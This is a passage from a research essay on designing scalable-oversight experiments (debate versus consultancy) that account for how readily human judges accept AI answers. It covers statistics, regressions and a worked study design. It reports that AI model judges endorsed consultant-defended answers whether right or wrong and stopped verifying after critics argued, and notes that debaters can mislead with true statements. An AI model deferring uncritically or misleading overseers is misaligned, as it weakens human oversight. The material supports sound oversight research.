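Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose research exposes 30% of the AI's errors and never casts doubt on a right answer. Someone who starts at 75% and finds nothing wrong should then be

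0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 81%

confident. But when research does expose an error, their confidence should drop to zero. Averaged over all the AI's wrong answers, it should fall from 75% to about 57%. The participants' confidence rose instead, so they were probably treating a failure to find contradictory evidence as stronger support than it was.

The participants' explanations fit this. One found nothing that contradicted the AI's answer and concluded that it must be right. Another couldn't settle a legal question and leaned toward the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". The AI was usually correct in this experiment, so deferring was reasonable for someone whose research hadn't settled the question.

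Half of the participants also received AI-written questions to guide their research. The questions didn't help. Participants who received them were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for the others. For the problems the AI had got wrong, legal, medical and Lojban experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Recchia and colleagues note that their null results apply to the simple protocols they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

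Recchia and colleagues separately recruited ten people to work without AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people with AI, and two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 among people who saw the AI's answer without the research questions. If each person had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation would be about 6 points from luck alone. The narrower spread among people who saw the AI's answers suggests that they mostly gave the same answers as each other, which may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. Because the group without AI was so small, this evidence is only suggestive.

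The freelancers spent a lot of time on each question and some had a good financial reason to be right, so saving effort can't be the whole explanation. Their belief in the AI's answer probably affected how they interpreted what they found. This doesn't show that they were receptive to AI in particular. People might look for confirmation of any plausible answer they see first, and nobody received the same answer under a human expert's name. The other experiments with a single assistant also lack this comparison.

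### When practice makes help harmful

The best sign that people defer to an AI more than its accuracy warrants comes from raters who had improved at the task. Jain and colleagues ran a third round of fact-checking with the same pool of people, many of whom had practised by then. Unaided accuracy on all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second round.

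Search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy on these sentences. People who saw the AI's full output, including its rating and confidence, were less accurate than unaided raters (70.0% against 74.1%, p = 0.004). The display gave a low confidence score for each sentence, but this evidently didn't protect people from the AI's mistakes.

If people and the AI make their mistakes independently, an AI that is right 60.5% of the time will be right in about 43% of its disagreements with a rater who is right 67.3% of the time. When the rater is right 74.1% of the time, that share falls to 35%. Practised raters should therefore have deferred less than newcomers, but they seem not to have reduced their deference enough. Alternatively, the long output may have distracted them from a checking method that already worked.

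Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may also have contributed to the combination's gain over unaided people, from 89.3% to 91.3% accuracy. The 89.3% came from the first round, and the 91.3% came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. When they tested practised raters in a single round, the combination scored 90.5% with the quotations and 90.3% without them. They also chose the 62% confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which may make all of these figures slightly too high.

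Combining people and AI still worked better than using the AI alone in both rounds, but the quotations may have contributed less than the difference between 89.3% and 91.3% suggests.

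## How to design studies that account for receptiveness

### Asking judges about AI

The easiest precaution is to ask judges about AI before the experiment. The best questions concern the upcoming task, such as "If an AI answered 100 questions like these, how many would it get right?", because beliefs about how well AI will do a specific task predict reliance better than general attitudes do. Researchers can use the answers to check whether the groups differ by chance in their trust in AI, and to test whether a protocol's advantage varies with that trust. In the COVID-19 debate experiment, judges rated their experience with AI tools, but the published results do not include the effect of that experience.

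Researchers can ask about trust in the AI as a whole or about confidence in one answer. Srinivasan and Thomason asked about the AI as a whole, and used a scale from 0 to 10 because it picks up smaller changes than the usual five- or seven-point scales. Asking about the AI as a whole also suits oversight experiments, where a rating of one answer would be almost the same as the judge's verdict.

Asking judges about their trust in AI might change how they behave. Someone who has just written that AI answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly may follow the consultant to stay consistent, and someone who has just called AI unreliable may look harder for mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason asked every participant to rate their trust after each problem, so we can't tell from their data whether giving a rating affected the next decision. Asking after the session avoids this problem, but judges may report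 whatever level of trust justifies their verdicts.

One solution is to ask judges about their trust in AI a week before the session, among questions on other topics. Another is to randomly assign judges to answer before or after the session, and compare how often the two groups accept the AI's answers. Responses given after the session can't measure prior trust, so only a minority of judges should answer then.

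### Recording more than the verdict

Asking judges for an answer before they see the AI's input shows who changed their minds and in which direction. Carro and colleagues did this, so they could tell that debate mainly stopped people abandoning right answers. The extra question takes a few seconds, but people who have committed to an answer may defend it. In an experiment that supplied one of the datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, participants predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. Some saw a computer's prediction first, and others saw it only after making their own. Oversight researchers could likewise skip the first answer for a random subset of judges. The problem is probably small when judges can't see the text, because they are guessing and have little to defend.

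Researchers should also report accuracy separately for the questions the AI gets right and those it gets wrong, because an overall average can conceal large differences between them. "Beyond AI advice" tested an alternative procedure in which nobody sees the AI's answer. Compared with ordinary AI advice, accuracy under this procedure was 10.4 percentage points higher when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. The alternative did better overall because the AIs were right 77% of the time. If those two differences stayed the same, ordinary advice would do better whenever the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. An experiment that made the AI right or wrong at random, with equal probability, would therefore slightly favour ordinary advice.

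*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* deals with the problem by replacing accuracy with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The score for right answers combines the share of the judge's "right" verdicts that are correct with the share of right answers that the judge identifies, and the score for wrong answers is calculated in the same way. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of 47%. Macro-F1 penalises one-sided judging, but it doesn't show which way the judge leans.

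The discrimination score d′ and the criterion c show this, but estimating them takes many questions. For a neutral judge with d′ = 1 who sees ten right and ten wrong answers, the standard error is about 0.3 for c and 0.6 for d′. With two of each, the standard errors are about 0.7 and 1.3, which are too large to support conclusions about an individual judge. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends estimating discrimination across several items.

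Pooling the judges' answers isn't a safe way round this, because a group whose members differ widely in receptiveness will look worse at spotting errors than any of them is. The accepting and sceptical judges in the worked example both have a d′ of 1, but on average they accept 62% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.6. A regression that gives each judge their own criterion avoids this problem.

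The criterion can also show how interfaces differ. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, people's criterion stayed close to where it was without AI when the AI helped them weigh possible answers instead of recommending one.

### Balancing the groups

To stop small groups from differing in receptiveness by chance, researchers can sort judges by their trust scores, form pairs with similar scores, and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair gets debate. Judges must fill in a questionnaire before assignment, and some will not come back for the main session.

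Carro and colleagues balanced their groups on prior belief after collecting the data. When one belief was over-represented, a script randomly deleted some responses from people who held it. This wasted data the researchers had paid for and still left a larger share of people with false beliefs in debate than in consultancy. Pairing participants by prior belief beforehand would have avoided both problems.

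### Changing receptiveness on purpose

Even if a study clearly finds that debate helps trusting judges more, the cause may be a difference in education or skill rather than trust. Researchers can rule this out by randomly choosing which judges to make more receptive.

Researchers could **vary the AI's accuracy**. For each problem, Srinivasan and Thomason drew a confidence score between 50% and 95% and made the simulated AI's answer right with that probability. They created a second, overconfident AI by lowering the probability of a right answer but leaving the score unchanged. This shows whether judges adjust to a better or worse AI, but each level of accuracy needs its own group of judges.

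Realistic accuracy levels also require more judges. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a judge who answers 20 questions sees one error on average, so it takes 400 judges to observe 400 responses to errors. At 50% accuracy, it takes 40. But overseers may face low error rates in practice. AISI expects that people auditing an AI might see almost entirely harmless output, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

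A cheaper option is to **vary what judges know about the AI**. The experimenter could tell a random half of the judges that the AI gets about 75% of such questions right, and tell the others nothing. This involves no deception if the figure is true. Recchia and colleagues told everyone that the model was mostly right, so they couldn't measure the effect of saying so. But the information gives judges a good reason to rely on the AI more, so a change in their behaviour includes sensible adjustment as well as any over-reliance.

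Judges could instead see different **track records**. Dietvorst and colleagues randomised who watched a model perform. Srinivasan and Thomason randomly gave each participant one of ten problem sequences, so chance determined whether the AI made its mistakes early. Their data could show how an early mistake affects reliance, separately from what people thought of AI beforehand, although ten sequences allow only a rough estimate. In an oversight experiment, researchers could give each judge eight practice questions, chosen so that the AI gets none wrong for some judges and three wrong for others. They should explain this selection afterwards, since some judges will otherwise leave with a false impression of the AI.

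**Swapping the source label** matches the definition of receptiveness most closely, because the judge reads the same words either way. Logg and colleagues did this with numbers, and Krügel and colleagues with moral advice. It is harder with a consultant, because the prose may reveal that an AI wrote it. A false label also deceives the participants. One way to avoid false labels is to have an AI draft each argument and a human editor check and approve it, then tell half the judges about the AI's role and the other half about the editor's.

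Researchers can also hide the source of the arguments, as Carro and colleagues did in their debates. This should reduce the influence of attitudes to AI, but judges can still guess, so it helps to ask them at the end who they thought wrote the arguments. Hiding the source also makes the experiment less like real oversight, where people will know they are dealing with an AI.

### When the experiment changes the judge

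Raji and Liu use a formula to describe how court judges respond to risk scores. When a score conflicts with the decision a court judge would otherwise make, the judge follows the score with probability J, which Raji and Liu call responsiveness.

If responsiveness depends on how often scores have appeared, then

J = b + a × (share of past cases with a score)

Here b is the court judge's baseline and a is the effect of exposure. Let ρ be how much the detention rate would rise if the court judge followed every score. When every case has a score, the effect on decisions is (b + a)ρ. When a coin toss decides which cases get a score, the measured effect is (b + a/2)ρ, so the experiment understates the effect of full use by aρ/2.

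The error can be larger if people respond to the scores only above some threshold. Suppose a court judge ignores the scores until they appear in more than 60% of cases and then follows all of them. An experiment that tosses a coin for each case would show scores in about half the cases and find almost no effect, even though showing them in every case would have the full effect.

If court judges respond less when they see too many "high risk" warnings, a study that tosses a coin to decide whether to show each warning will overstate the warnings' effect, because it halves the number judges see.

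Any such change in responsiveness violates a standard assumption in analyzing experiments, that the treatment of one case does not affect the decision in another. Raji and Liu's data came from a Wisconsin trial with one court judge, who saw scores in the even-numbered cases. The trial's researchers checked for such effects by shuffling the order of the cases in their analysis and found no significant ones. Raji and Liu point out that this test can't detect the problem, because shuffling doesn't change the overall share of cases with scores.

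A study can avoid the problem by giving some court judges scores in every case and others none. Economists use similar designs when helping some job seekers might affect the prospects of others. However, the number of decision-makers then limits precision, so a study with thousands of cases but only four court judges would be very imprecise.

It is safer to keep each judge in one protocol and match the share of questions with AI to the AI's intended use. Mixing questions with and without AI in one session removes the need for a separate baseline group, but if Raji and Liu are right about exposure, judges would then follow the AI less than they would in a job where it always offers an answer. Their model is a hypothesis about behaviour that researchers have yet to test on people judging AI arguments.

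Receptiveness may also change over a longer period. To test this, researchers could follow judges for several weeks, put the questions in random order, and compare how often the judges accept wrong answers at the start and at the end. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers worked for several weeks, and Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to a chatbot for four, but neither study tracked acceptance of wrong answers in this way. Such a study needs a group that works without AI, because practice alone changes how much people should rely on AI. It also needs to record who leaves, because if sceptics drop out first, the remaining judges will seem more receptive than before even if nobody has changed.

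### The regression

Suppose each judge answers several questions under one protocol. A suitable regression for whether a verdict is correct is

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁D + β₂R + β₃(D × R) + u + v

D is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy, and R is the judge's trust score, shifted so that its average is zero. The logit is the log-odds. β₁ is debate's advantage among judges with average trust, and β₃ is how much that advantage changes with each point of trust. The random effect u allows some judges to be better than others, and v allows some questions to be harder than others. Without u, the analysis would treat eight verdicts from one person as if they came from eight people.

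Recchia and colleagues planned models with random effects for participants and questions, along with several other variables. With only four questions per participant, some of these models failed to converge or estimated a variance as zero, so the team also reported simpler ones. Asking each participant more questions and including fewer extra variables would make these problems less likely.

In ordinary consultancy, this regression can miss receptiveness entirely, because receptive judges gain on right answers about what they lose on wrong ones. A second regression should therefore ask whether the judge accepts the consultant's answer:

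z[P(accept)] = α + δA + γR + η(A × R) + u + v

A is ½ when the consultant is right and −½ when it is wrong. For a judge with average trust, −α is the criterion c and δ is the discrimination score d′. A positive γ means that trusting judges accept more right answers and more wrong ones, and a negative η means they are worse at telling the two apart.

### Why interactions need more judges

If N judges each give one verdict, half under each protocol, the standard error of debate's advantage is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single verdict (about 0.48 at 65% accuracy). To test whether the advantage differs between trusting and sceptical judges, the researcher estimates it separately in each half of the sample and subtracts one estimate from the other. The standard error of this difference is 4σ/√N, twice as large, because each estimate uses half as many judges and the variances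 of the two estimates add. Measuring the difference as precisely as the overall advantage therefore takes four times as many judges.

The table shows how many judges a study needs for an 80% chance of finding an effect at the 5% significance level. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts from the same judge.

| Effect to detect | Judges with one verdict each | Judges with eight verdicts each |
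|---|---|---|
| Debate is 10 points more accurate | 710 | 150 |
| Debate's advantage is 10 points larger in one half of the judges | 2,900 | 610 |
| Debate's advantage is 5 points larger in one half of the judges | 11,400 | 2,400 |

Carro and colleagues calculated that 200 people would be enough to detect a "medium" interaction between protocol and prior belief across their five protocols. But for right-or-wrong verdicts with accuracy near 50%, a medium interaction is very large. The accuracy gap between judges whose prior beliefs are true and those whose prior beliefs are false would have to vary across protocols with a standard deviation of about 25 points. They recruited more than 200 people, but only 172 were in the direct comparison of debate with consultancy.

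Recchia and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Participants moved toward the model's answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong, a difference of 0.71. Reading arguments for both sides changed this difference by an estimated 0.25 (p = 0.48). The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.35, so the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 1.0, which is larger than the difference itself. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

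The number of judges needed also depends on how trust is measured and analyzed. Splitting judges into "high trust" and "low trust" at the median loses about as much information as dropping a third of the judges, so using the full score is better. If only 70% of the variation in the score reflects real differences in trust, the study needs about 1.4 times as many judges as it would with an error-free score.

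### Scoring the claims within a debate

Researchers can learn little from a debate's verdict about how readily the judge believes AI, because both debaters are AIs. One proposal is to have judges rate individual claims as well. In the lighthouse example, the judge would rate "the oil can was empty" and "the keeper had no other oil" on a scale from false to true, report their confidence in each rating, and then pick a winner. Researchers could compute d′ and c from the ratings, along with meta-d′, which measures how well a judge's confidence separates their right ratings from their wrong ones.

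If judges rated each claim, a debate with twelve claims would yield twelve ratings instead of one verdict. The ratings could also show how receptive a judge is, because a judge who believes unsupported claims from both debaters has a low criterion for accepting AI claims, even if the verdict is right. Researchers could check whether the low criterion is specific to AI by telling some judges that the same debate was between humans.

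The main weakness is that debaters can mislead with true statements. The oil can really was empty, for example, so a judge could rate that claim correctly and still choose the wrong answer. A high d′ on claims therefore doesn't show that someone is a good judge of debates. Experts would also have to decide which claims are true, and ratings from the same debate are not independent. Rating every claim can also make people read more carefully, which could change the result the ratings are supposed to explain.

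The proposal adds a third AI that flags claims likely to exploit human biases. A receptive judge may also trust these flags too readily, so it would be better to test the ratings without this advisor first. The ratings seem most useful in a larger study that uses them with only a random subset of judges, so that researchers can see whether they affect accuracy.

### Language models as judges

Model judges make large experiments affordable. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions from models, about 150 times as many as from people. But model judges have biases too. "Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models" reports that they were more likely to endorse an answer after a consultant defended it, whether or not it was right. In three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage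 points, with little change in the share of right answers it rejected.

The leaning also differs between models. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject answers before it had read any arguments, so the critic helped mainly by getting it to accept more correct answers. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges checked answers much less often after a critic had argued, and treated its objection as something to summarise rather than verify. A person might do the same, but we can't tell from this experiment how often.

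Debate can make model judges less accurate and human judges more accurate. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged without an assigned belief, its accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after consultancy and from 85% to 79% after debate, whereas Carro and colleagues' human judges became more accurate after debate. Telling a model to act like a sceptical person is unlikely to solve this. When the researchers tried to give small models a false or true general belief, the models' first answers matched that belief only 79% of the time, even with the most effective combination of methods. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of method.

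Model judges are therefore mainly useful for testing materials, for example by finding questions that are too easy or transcripts in which one side is much stronger.

### Neutral judges or realistic ones

Researchers choose judges in different ways. One approach is to hold the judges' characteristics constant so that any difference in results must come from the protocol. Carro and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs, partly to make their experiments comparable. The other approach is to reproduce the conditions of real oversight, as Recchia and colleagues did by studying people who knew the AI was usually right.

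Holding receptiveness constant makes results less noisy and easier to compare between laboratories, but the gain is limited. In the example with eight verdicts per judge, removing every stable difference between judges would reduce the number of judges needed to detect a ten-point advantage from 150 to about 90, and receptiveness is only one of those differences. Researchers would also have to turn away most volunteers, and people with the same questionnaire score can still behave differently. Above all, an advantage found by testing only neutral judges might disappear among the people who will do the work.

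A better approach is to recruit judges with a wide range of attitudes, estimate the advantage at each level, and then weight the levels to match the intended overseers. Carro and colleagues' data illustrate this for prior belief. Judges with true general beliefs ended at 70.2% accuracy in debate and 58.3% in consultancy, while those with false beliefs ended at 44.4% in debate and 34.4% in consultancy. Weighting both kinds of judge equally gives debate a lead of 11 points. The raw lead was only 9 points because the debate group contained more people with false beliefs. If 90% of overseers held true beliefs, the lead would be nearly 12 points, so the mix of overseers makes little difference here.

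Nobody yet knows the right weights for receptiveness, but a short questionnaire for people who evaluate models professionally would give a first estimate. Weighting also can't represent people unlike anyone in the sample, or account for the different ways a specialist and a crowd worker with the same trust score may use an AI's arguments. Holding receptiveness constant is still reasonable for a small pilot that only tests whether a protocol can work.

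### A worked design

The following study would compare debate with consultancy and test whether the result depends on receptiveness.

**Materials.** The researchers choose 48 short stories that the judges have not read, each with a question and two answers. For every story, an AI writes a debate and two consultancies (one for each answer), all of the same length. A human editor checks and approves each argument. Judges read finished transcripts, so the arguments don't depend on who is judging. Judges also can't ask questions, which might weaken consultancy, but preliminary tests for "Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models" found that letting model judges ask questions had no significant effect.

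**Groups.** Each of 1,200 judges reads eight stories under one protocol:

| Group | Judges | What the researchers tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 400 | One debater defends the right answer |
| Ordinary consultancy | 400 | The consultant is right on four of the eight stories |
| More reliable consultant | 400 | The consultant is right on six of the eight stories |

Within each group, half the judges learn that an AI drafted the arguments, and the other half learn that an editor checked and approved them. Both statements are true. The third group imitates open consultancy, but each judge still has two wrong answers to catch.

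A week before the session, 960 of the judges fill in a questionnaire in which they estimate how many of 100 such questions an AI would get right and answer a few questions about trust, mixed with others on unrelated topics. The researchers divide these judges into sets of six with similar trust scores, then randomly assign one person from each set to each combination of group and label. The other 240 judges, chosen at random, fill in the questionnaire after the session, so the researchers assign them at random without matching them on trust.

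During the session, judges give a probability for each answer, read the transcript, and then give a final probability. Every story comes with AI arguments, so all judges have the same exposure. Judges learn the right answers only at the end, so feedback can't change their receptiveness partway through. They then say who they thought wrote the arguments. At about an hour per person and £12 an hour, paying participants would cost £14,400 before platform fees.

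**Analysis.** The researchers register the two regressions in advance, with trust and the label as separate predictors. Under the assumptions in the sample-size table, the study can reliably detect a 4.4-point difference in accuracy between debate and ordinary consultancy. It can detect a change in that difference between the two labels only if the change is at least 8.7 points. Acceptance is a more sensitive measure, and the study can detect an effect of the label on acceptance as small as 6.5 points within ordinary consultancy. It can also detect a 5.7-point effect of asking about trust by comparing consultancy judges who answered the questionnaire early with those who answered it late.

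**Interpreting the results.** Suppose debate judges are right 70% of the time under either label. In ordinary consultancy, where the consultant is right half the time, judges given the AI label accept 75% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, while those given the editor label accept 68% and 44%. Both consultancy groups score 62%, so debate leads by eight points and the label seems not to matter. But if the consultant were right 90% of the time and judges accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, consultancy would score 72% with the AI label, beating debate, and 67% with the editor label, still behind it.

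The group with the more reliable consultant tests whether judges keep the same thresholds. If they do, judges who know about the AI should score about 68%. If they score clearly higher and also accept more of both correct and incorrect answers, they have probably lowered their thresholds for a better AI, and the 72% forecast is too low.
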